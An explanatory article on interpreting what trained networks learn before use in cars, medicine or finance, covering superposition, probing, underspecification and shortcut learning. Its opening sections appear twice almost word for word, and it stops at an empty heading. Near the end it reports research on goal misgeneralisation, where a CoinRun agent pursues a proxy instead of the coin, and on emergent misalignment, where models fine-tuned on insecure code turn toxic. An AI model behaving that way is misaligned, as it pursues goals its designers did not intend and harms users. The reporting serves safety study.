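# Understanding what AI models have learned before using them in safety-critical systems

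## What is a learned representation, and who studies it?

A learned representation is the pattern of internal values by which a trained neural network encodes something about its input, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph or a red traffic light ahead. These patterns form during training without anyone specifying them, and the engineers who trained the network usually cannot say what they are until someone analyzes the finished model. This work is called representation analysis. Its most ambitious part is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a network's internal computation step by step. Computer scientists at universities and AI companies do most of this work, along with some neuroscientists and philosophers. Their results bear on the dispute over whether anyone should put a model in charge of a car, an aircraft, a power plant or a trading portfolio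 before somebody has examined its internal workings.

### From a camera image to a list of numbers

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of other numbers, adds another list, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces every negative value with zero (the "ReLU"). With ReLU, a layer computes *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list and *h* the outgoing one. Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*, called parameters or weights, and they stay fixed when the network is used. The entries of *h*, called activations, are the outputs of individual "neurons" and change with every input.

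In *RedLight-VLA* (2026), Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm describe an experimental driving model that illustrates every step from image to "red light". The input is five frames from a front camera, about half a second of video. At 480 by 960 pixels per frame and three colour values per pixel, that is nearly seven million numbers. A vision network turns the frames into activations. A small language model (about 0.6 billion parameters) combines these with numbers for the car's recent motion and its route, and a decoder turns the result into a path for the next five seconds. The team reserved one slot among the language model's output activations for the traffic light. A small extra network takes only that slot as input and produces two numbers, one for whether a light applies to this car and one for whether it is red or green.

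Training sets the parameters by reducing error, over and over. For every recorded moment, the target is the path that an expert driver really took. A program measures the gap between that path and the predicted one, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would widen or narrow the gap, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that narrows it. Then it moves on to the next batch of recordings. Nothing in this basic procedure mentions traffic lights. A model may come to encode the colour of the lamp because the colour helps to predict when the driver braked. Or it may come to encode the brake lights of the car in front, which predict much the same thing on most days. (The error figure can fail to separate the two, a problem that goes by the name of underspecification.)

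The Qualcomm team added a second error term, which penalises the model whenever the reserved slot yields the wrong colour. Models are usually trained without such a term, so analysts have to search the finished model for what it has learned. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) took a simple model that plans a path from a single camera and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They then edited images to create two versions of a scene that differed in, for example, the state of the traffic light, and found features that responded to the change.

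A model can encode a red light and still fail to stop for it, though. Even with the extra error term, and a second change that gave more weight to braking and pulling away, which are rare, the Qualcomm model's planned paths at red lights overshot the stop line 6.8 per cent of the time, down from 7.3 per cent. False stops at green rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent.

### Features, directions and superposition

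A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and an image with a red light gives the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), while an image with a green light gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.7). Subtracting the second activation from the first and ignoring the third gives a score of 0.8 for the red image and −0.7 for the green one, so a positive score means red and a negative score means green. The weights in this calculation, (1, −1, 0), define a direction, and the score measures how far an image's activations lie along it. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other neurons have a weight of zero. To find such a direction in a real model, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another model's activations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026)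 describes linear probes, which use weighted sums like the one above, as a standard method for measuring what a network has learned.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer a mechanical reason why a network might represent features as directions. Each layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. In this linear picture, the activations for an image are approximately a sum, *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *W*₁ is the direction for the first feature and *x*₁ is how strongly that feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several counterexamples and concludes that the linear picture holds in some settings but is not a universal law.

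Researchers have also struggled to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which would include absurd combinations such as cat-plus-car, and "any property that humans understand", which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned but humans didn't know about. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes what the model does. For safety purposes this stricter definition seems right, because a property that analysts can read from the activations but that doesn't affect the model's behaviour can't explain that behaviour.

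Some neurons come close to representing a single feature, but others respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one such neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and visualisation revealed no subtle property shared by cats and cars. Neurons like this make analysis much harder, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections. The paper also describes a clean car detector in the same network, but the next layer spreads the car feature across a group of neurons that mostly detect dogs.

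In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours that have to be stored in only two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of the examples, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

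Trigonometry shows why the absence of other features matters so much. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and then applying ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow that points exactly along direction 2. The reading there is 0.62, while the readings for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19. After the subtraction and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, even though it is absent from the input.

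Superposition therefore helps a model when features rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. In driving, a feature can easily be both rare and safety-critical. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that hard braking takes up very little of a driving log, though failing to brake is far worse than cruising slightly imperfectly. Ordinary training minimizes average error without giving dangerous errors extra weight, so there is some reason to expect that the features an inspector most wants to find will be among those that share space. This is an inference from theory and toy models, and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains what happens in large models.

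### A short history

Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations, in which a concept is spread over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. Barez and colleagues date the modern effort to study learned representations to the first successes of deep learning with images. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the layers of an image network and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the later ones. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, much of it in language research, where researchers tested whether word classes or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) credits the linear probe to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in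 2016, and mentions a later probe that recovered the state of the board from the activations of a model that played Othello.

The circuits programme, which Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, was more ambitious. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable part of the computation, and Olah and colleagues claimed that researchers could read meaningful algorithms from the weights that connect features. From about 2022, researchers applied the same approach to language models. By the middle of 2024, they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters, and research communities that had worked separately on vision and on language were coming together under the name mechanistic interpretability.

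Researchers from Oxford, Edinburgh, Tel Aviv and MIT, among other universities, and from organisations such as Anthropic and EleutherAI wrote the 2026 survey. People also move between universities and other organisations. Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, interviewed Thomas Fel, who works on vision models, as he was leaving Harvard's Kempner Institute for Goodfire AI, a company that does only interpretability research.

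### Why researchers compare it with natural science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the study of neural networks resembles biology because networks "aren't built; they're grown". No human planned how the model should do its task, so researchers study the finished model much as physicists study the weather. But they have far better access than physicists do, since they can record every activation exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and change any internal value at will. Fel prefers "glass box" to "black box" because all the numbers are visible and nobody yet knows what they mean.

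Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen after an edit to its weights, and that a wrong prediction would count against the explanation. Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. They tested these neurons with artificial curves at many angles, and rotated natural images until one neuron stopped responding and the next started. Finally, they built an imitation of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Kästner and Crook, two philosophers at Bayreuth, treat this work as the model case in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit's more than 50,000 parameters implement an algorithm that can be described in a few English sentences.

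A sceptic can object that biologists have studied the brain for decades and still cannot explain how it works. Kästner and Crook reply that neuroscientists have never had complete access to the brain, which seems to me a good reply, though a limited one.

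## What is a learned representation, and who studies it?

A learned representation is the pattern of internal values by which a trained neural network encodes something about its input, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph or the color of a traffic light. These patterns form during training without anyone programming them, and the engineers who trained the network usually cannot identify them without studying the finished model. This study is called representation analysis. Its most ambitious part, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's internal computation step by step. Computer scientists at universities and AI companies do most of this work, along with some neuroscientists and philosophers. Their results bear on the dispute over whether anyone should let such a model control a car, an aircraft, a power plant or a trading book before someone has examined what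 it learned.

### From a camera image to a list of numbers

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of other numbers, adds another list, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the "ReLU", which replaces every negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer with this function computes *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list, *W* is the grid, *b* is the added list, and *h* is the outgoing list. The numbers in *W* and *b* are the parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay fixed in use. The entries of *h* are the activations, which change with every input, and each is the output of one "neuron".

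*RedLight-VLA* (2026), by Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, describes an experimental driving model that illustrates every step from image to "red light". The input is five frames from a front camera, covering about half a second. Each frame is 480 by 960 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is nearly seven million numbers. A vision network turns the frames into activations. A small language model (about 0.6 billion parameters) combines these with numbers for the car's recent motion and its route, and a decoder turns the result into a path for the next five seconds. The team reserved one slot in the language model's output activations for the traffic light. A small extra network reads only that slot and produces two numbers, one for whether a light applies to this car and one for whether it is red or green.

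Training sets the parameters by reducing error, over and over. For every recorded moment, the target is the path that an expert driver really took. A program measures the gap between that path and the predicted one, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would widen or narrow the gap, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that narrows it. Then it moves on to the next batch of recordings. Nothing in this basic procedure mentions traffic lights. A model may come to encode the colour of the lamp because the colour helps to predict when the driver braked. Or it may come to encode the brake lights of the car in front, which predict much the same thing on most days. (The error figure can fail to separate the two, a problem that goes by the name of underspecification.)

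The Qualcomm team added a second error term, which penalises the model whenever the reserved slot yields the wrong colour. Models are usually trained without such a term, so analysts have to search the finished model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a simple model that plans a path from a single camera. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The researchers then edited images to create pairs of scenes that differed in, for example, the state of the traffic light, and found particular features that responded to the change.

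A model can encode a red light and still fail to stop for it, though. Even with the extra error term, and a second change that gave more weight to rare braking and pulling away, the Qualcomm model planned paths that overshot the stop line at red lights 6.8 per cent of the time, down from 7.3 per cent. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent.

### Features, directions and superposition

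A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations. For example, in an invented layer with three neurons, an image with a red light might give the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), and an image with a green light (0.2, 0.9, 0.7). Subtracting the second activation from the first and ignoring the third gives a score of 0.8 for the red image and −0.7 for the green one, so the sign of the score gives the colour. The weights used here, (1, −1, 0), define a direction, and the score measures how far an image lies along it. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other neurons have a weight of zero. To find such a direction in a real model, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another model's activations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes linear probes, which use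 weighted sums like the one above, as a standard method for measuring what a network has learned.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a mechanical reason why models would represent features as directions. Each layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. In this picture, the activations for an image are a sum, *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *W*₁ is the direction for the first feature and *x*₁ is how strongly that feature is present. This linear picture is an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists several counterexamples and concludes that the picture holds in some settings but is not a universal law.

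Researchers have also struggled to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which would include absurdities such as cat-plus-car, and "any property that humans understand", which would exclude an unknown chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes what the model does. That stricter requirement seems right for safety purposes, because a property that analysts can read from the activations cannot explain the steering if it has no effect on it.

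Some neurons stand for nearly one feature each, but others respond to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualisation revealed no subtle property that cats and cars share; the neuron responds to them as separate features. Such neurons make analysis much harder, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections. The paper also describes a clean car detector in the same network, whose content the next layer spreads over a group of neurons that mostly detect dogs.

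Researchers call it superposition when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so that features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of the examples, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

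The angles between the directions show why absence matters. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying ReLU sets all but feature 1's to zero. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to one that points exactly along direction 2. The reading there is 0.62, while the readings for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19. The same steps leave a positive reading only for feature 2, which is absent.

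Superposition therefore helps when features rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. In driving, a feature can easily be both rare and safety-critical. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that hard braking makes up very little of a driving log, though failing to brake is far worse than cruising slightly imperfectly. Ordinary training minimizes average error without giving extra weight to dangerous mistakes. This gives some reason to expect that the features an inspector most wants to find will be among those that share space. That expectation is an inference from theory and toy models, and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains what happens in large models.

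### A short history

The idea that a network spreads a concept over many units goes back decades. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn such distributed representations, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. Barez and colleagues date the modern effort to the first practical successes of deep learning. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the layers of an image network and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, much of it in language research that tested whether word classes or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) credits the linear probe to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016, and mentions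 a later probe that recovered the state of the board from the activations of a model that played Othello.

The circuits programme, which Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, was more ambitious. They claimed that researchers could read meaningful algorithms from the weights that connect features. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. From about 2022, researchers applied the same approach to language models. By the middle of 2024, they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters, and the separate communities working on vision and language were coming together under the name mechanistic interpretability.

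The 2026 survey is by researchers from universities including Oxford, Edinburgh, Tel Aviv and MIT, and from organisations such as Anthropic and EleutherAI. People also move between universities and these kinds of organisations. Thomas Fel, who works on vision models, was leaving Harvard's Kempner Institute for Goodfire AI, a small company specialising in interpretability research, when Lang (2026) interviewed him for *A Beautiful Puzzle*.

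### Why researchers compare it with natural science

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the comparison between biology and the study of neural networks by arguing that networks "aren't built; they're grown". Nobody planned how the model should do its task, so researchers have to study the trained model much as a physicist studies the weather. They have far better access than the physicist, because they can record every activation exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and change any internal value at will. Fel prefers "glass box" to "black box" because all the numbers are visible, but nobody yet knows what they mean.

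The comparison also sets a standard of proof. Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. They tested these neurons with artificial curves at many angles and rotated natural images until one neuron stopped firing and the next one started. They also built an imitation by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as the exemplary case. More than 50,000 parameters implement an algorithm that can be described in a few English sentences.

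Kästner and Crook, who are philosophers at Bayreuth, argue that researchers have a kind of access to AI models that neuroscientists have never had to the brain. This partly answers sceptics who point out that biologists still cannot explain how the brain works after decades of study. A harder problem is that findings about one model may not hold for others. The law of the pendulum covers every pendulum, but a finding about InceptionV1 might apply only to that network. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other image networks, but they called their evidence for universal features anecdotal. Fel told Lang that in the morning the field looks to him like comparative anatomy, with the same structures recurring across species, but at night he thinks that everyone has to start again with each new model. If the second view is right, a carmaker that retrains its driving model every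 few months might have to repeat the analysis each time.

### What an explanation explains

Much of the work called "explainable AI" aims only to explain individual decisions. LIME, one such method, fits a simple model that shows which parts of the input counted most towards a particular classification. Counterfactual methods find a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome, which is useful to someone whose loan application was rejected. If a self-driving car stopped at a junction, LIME might highlight the traffic light. It would not show how the network turned those pixels into a decision to brake, or what the network would do if the sun were behind the light. Kästner and Crook quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that such methods leave out too much detail to show what the black box is doing, and they add that collecting many explanations of single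 decisions does not fix this.

Explaining a mechanism means finding the internal parts that produce a whole class of behaviour. One example involves CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential region is correct but not very informative. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, so a probe alone, which meets only the first condition, does not qualify.

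Another option is to build a model that is readable from the start. A concept bottleneck model passes its computation through a layer of concepts that humans named in advance, so a driving model might have to classify a traffic light as "red", "green" or "no light" before deciding whether to brake. The usual drawback is lower accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. Other designs limit how many connections or activations the network can use at once and let it learn its own features. The Qualcomm model falls in between, since its traffic-light slot is readable by design but the path to the steering can also bypass it.

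### Which uses are safety-critical

A use is safety-critical if a failure can kill or seriously injure people, or do harm on a comparable scale. The same weakness can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. CLIP's confusion about apples is harmless in a photo library, but Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. They note that no single definition of a "safe" AI system holds across all domains, though most accounts refer to physical and psychological harm to people.

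Finance fits that description badly. Nobody dies when a trading model misprices a bond, and engineers would not ordinarily class the model with a reactor's control system. Finance is included here because losses can spread. Banks and funds owe one another money and hold many of the same assets, so a model that sells in error lowers prices for every other holder, and some of those holders may then have to sell as well. If enough of them do, people who never traded anything lose savings, jobs and access to credit. This argument applies to the financial system and to models whose errors could spread through it, but not to a small fund that loses its own investors' money. For most individual trading models, the case for including them is much weaker than for a car's brakes.

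## Why does the training code not tell us what a model has learned?

A carmaker can understand its training code without knowing what its driving model has learned. Studying the code would be easier, because it is short and hardly changes, while the model has to be analysed again after every retraining. But Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines after an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap nor Kording knew anyone who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

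### What the code fixes and what it leaves open

The code specifies the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect, and this limits the functions the network can compute. It also specifies the objective, which is the error that training reduces, and the update rule, which changes the weights after each batch. Most of what the model learns comes from the data set that the code points to. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work this out from a learning rule.

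They doubt that anyone can compress such knowledge into a readable form. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and any list a player writes leaves out rules that still matter a good deal. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the shrunken versions are unreadable.

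This argument is about descriptions complete enough to replace the network. A safety inspector may need to know much less, such as whether braking depends on the traffic light or on the car in front. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model of how people move their eyes could be useful for prediction, and that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network that plays the video game Breakout, whose weights were written by a language model, Astra, without any training. Two language models each translated the weights back into a Python program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had set only about 4 per cent of the weights, whereas a network that learned by trial and error used nearly all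 of its weights, so the result is weak evidence about trained networks.

In principle, the code, the data and the random starting weights determine the final weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers can know an artificial network's connections, its learning rule and every example it was trained on, and asks whether they can say anything about its behaviour without simulating it in detail. Running the training code produces the weights, but it doesn't show how the network will respond to untested inputs.

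### The same code can produce different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Suppose the training examples come from a distribution *P*. Training looks for a function *f* with a low expected error, *R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], where *X* is an input drawn from *P*, *Y* is the right answer and ℓ measures the mistake. The standard test estimates *R*(*f*) on fresh examples from *P*. If many functions have nearly the same low error, neither training nor the test can distinguish between them, and the problem is underspecified.

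The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.4, *D* = 5 and β = 0.3, *D* = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well, and more early counts would not show which pair is right. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair implies that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 30 per cent.

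For neural networks, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so affects the starting weights, among other things. The team also took BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger image collection, and trained 30 copies further on ImageNet with different seeds and starting schemes. They tested all the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

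| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in scores between copies is the evidence for underspecification, since the drop in the averages is a familiar weakness that all the copies share. On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 one standard deviation above the average scores about 22 per cent and one standard deviation below scores about 17 per cent, although their scores on the standard test are almost the same. A copy's standard score also barely predicted its score on the distorted images. The seed mattered much less when the distortion was a change in brightness, so the training does determine some of a model's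 properties, but not all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. The versions differed in their seed and in the type of recurrent unit, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the standard evaluation. Hospitals usually measure creatinine, the blood marker for this condition, in the morning, but also test patients who need closer monitoring at other hours. The time of a test therefore reflects hospital routine. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were at different points in the patients' records from those that flipped in the other.

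Researchers can learn more by watching the training than by reading the code. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra describes text classifiers that her team retrained with new random seeds. The classifiers fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. Using copies saved during training, the team found that some runs moved to the better cluster, while those at the centre of a cluster settled more firmly into it. The weaker cluster therefore did not contain only slower runs that would catch up later. Saphra recommends analysing intermediate copies as well as the final one.

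### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Sometimes the data favour the wrong solution. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

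A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. A controlled experiment, using training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital, makes the explanation more convincing. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana. A separate network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, so the cue was available to the model.

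The hospital is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, because a model that ignored the hospital would score worse on the standard test. Retraining with another seed would probably not help, because the objective rewards the shortcut.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) identified particular shortcuts in X-ray images. Following a common practice of the time, the team took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays labelled negative for COVID-19 from another. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. Heat maps of the influential pixels often highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the collections.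 When the team swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. The models seemed to use some real signs of disease in the lungs too, but the researchers attribute only a minority of the performance to them.

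### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward matched the designers' goal exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

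They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one in training. Unlike the image classifiers, agents trained with different seeds behaved consistently, so retraining the model several times and looking for disagreements would not have exposed the fault.

"Run to the end" is only a rough description of what the agent learned. The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic's values, it would have stopped beside the wall, but it kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even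 though they were trained together on the same reward.

Success rates can hide this sort of failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because an agent heading right will often hit the coin by accident. Without that comparison, the first agent might look like a moderately good coin collector.

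### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide a more recent example. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) starts from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. This effect, now called emergent misalignment, varied by model and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

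Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Because the educational examples also contained flawed code, the flaws alone cannot explain the toxic answers. The answers depended on the context in which the flaws appeared. A fine-tuning program only makes the example answers more probable and contains no line about that context.

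*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The model may instead have acquired a general tendency to cause harm, of which writing insecure code was one example. Both explanations predict toxic answers, so it is hard to tell from the answers alone which is correct.

### How far better data and broader tests help

Engineers can respond by collecting better data, which worked in several of these experiments. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each built to detect a single cue in an X-ray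 collection. If such a model can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the collection contains that shortcut. The models could separate the images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection that came from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

These repairs all depend on somebody having thought of the right cue. The CoinRun levels already varied widely in layout, but the coin was still always at the right-hand end. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, so position could not serve as a shortcut. When the agent was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training data had never shown whether colour or shape was supposed to matter. Similarly, a data set that passes a check for sharpness and contrast may contain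 a third cue that nobody checked for. When DeGrave and colleagues took both their positive and their negative images from one region of Spain, the models still did well on internal tests and badly elsewhere. The BiT results show that scale does not remove the problem either.

Broader testing has a similar limit. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for each application, but they found that a model's result on one such test often didn't predict its result on another. They also treat each result as applying only to the trained copy that was tested, so a retrained model needs testing again. Testing at a new hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. In the COVID-19 study, some differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both data sets, so a model could rely on them and still score fairly well on the outside data.

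Still, researchers found nearly all the faults in these studies by testing the models' behaviour. They moved a coin, changed a clock or tried data from another hospital, and didn't need to trace a circuit. Even the COVID-19 team, which used heat maps to find suspicious regions, confirmed that they mattered by editing images and measuring the output. The experiments show that code and standard test scores leave important properties of a model unknown, but that a well-chosen test can sometimes reveal them without any analysis of the model's internals.

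## How do researchers find out what a model represents?

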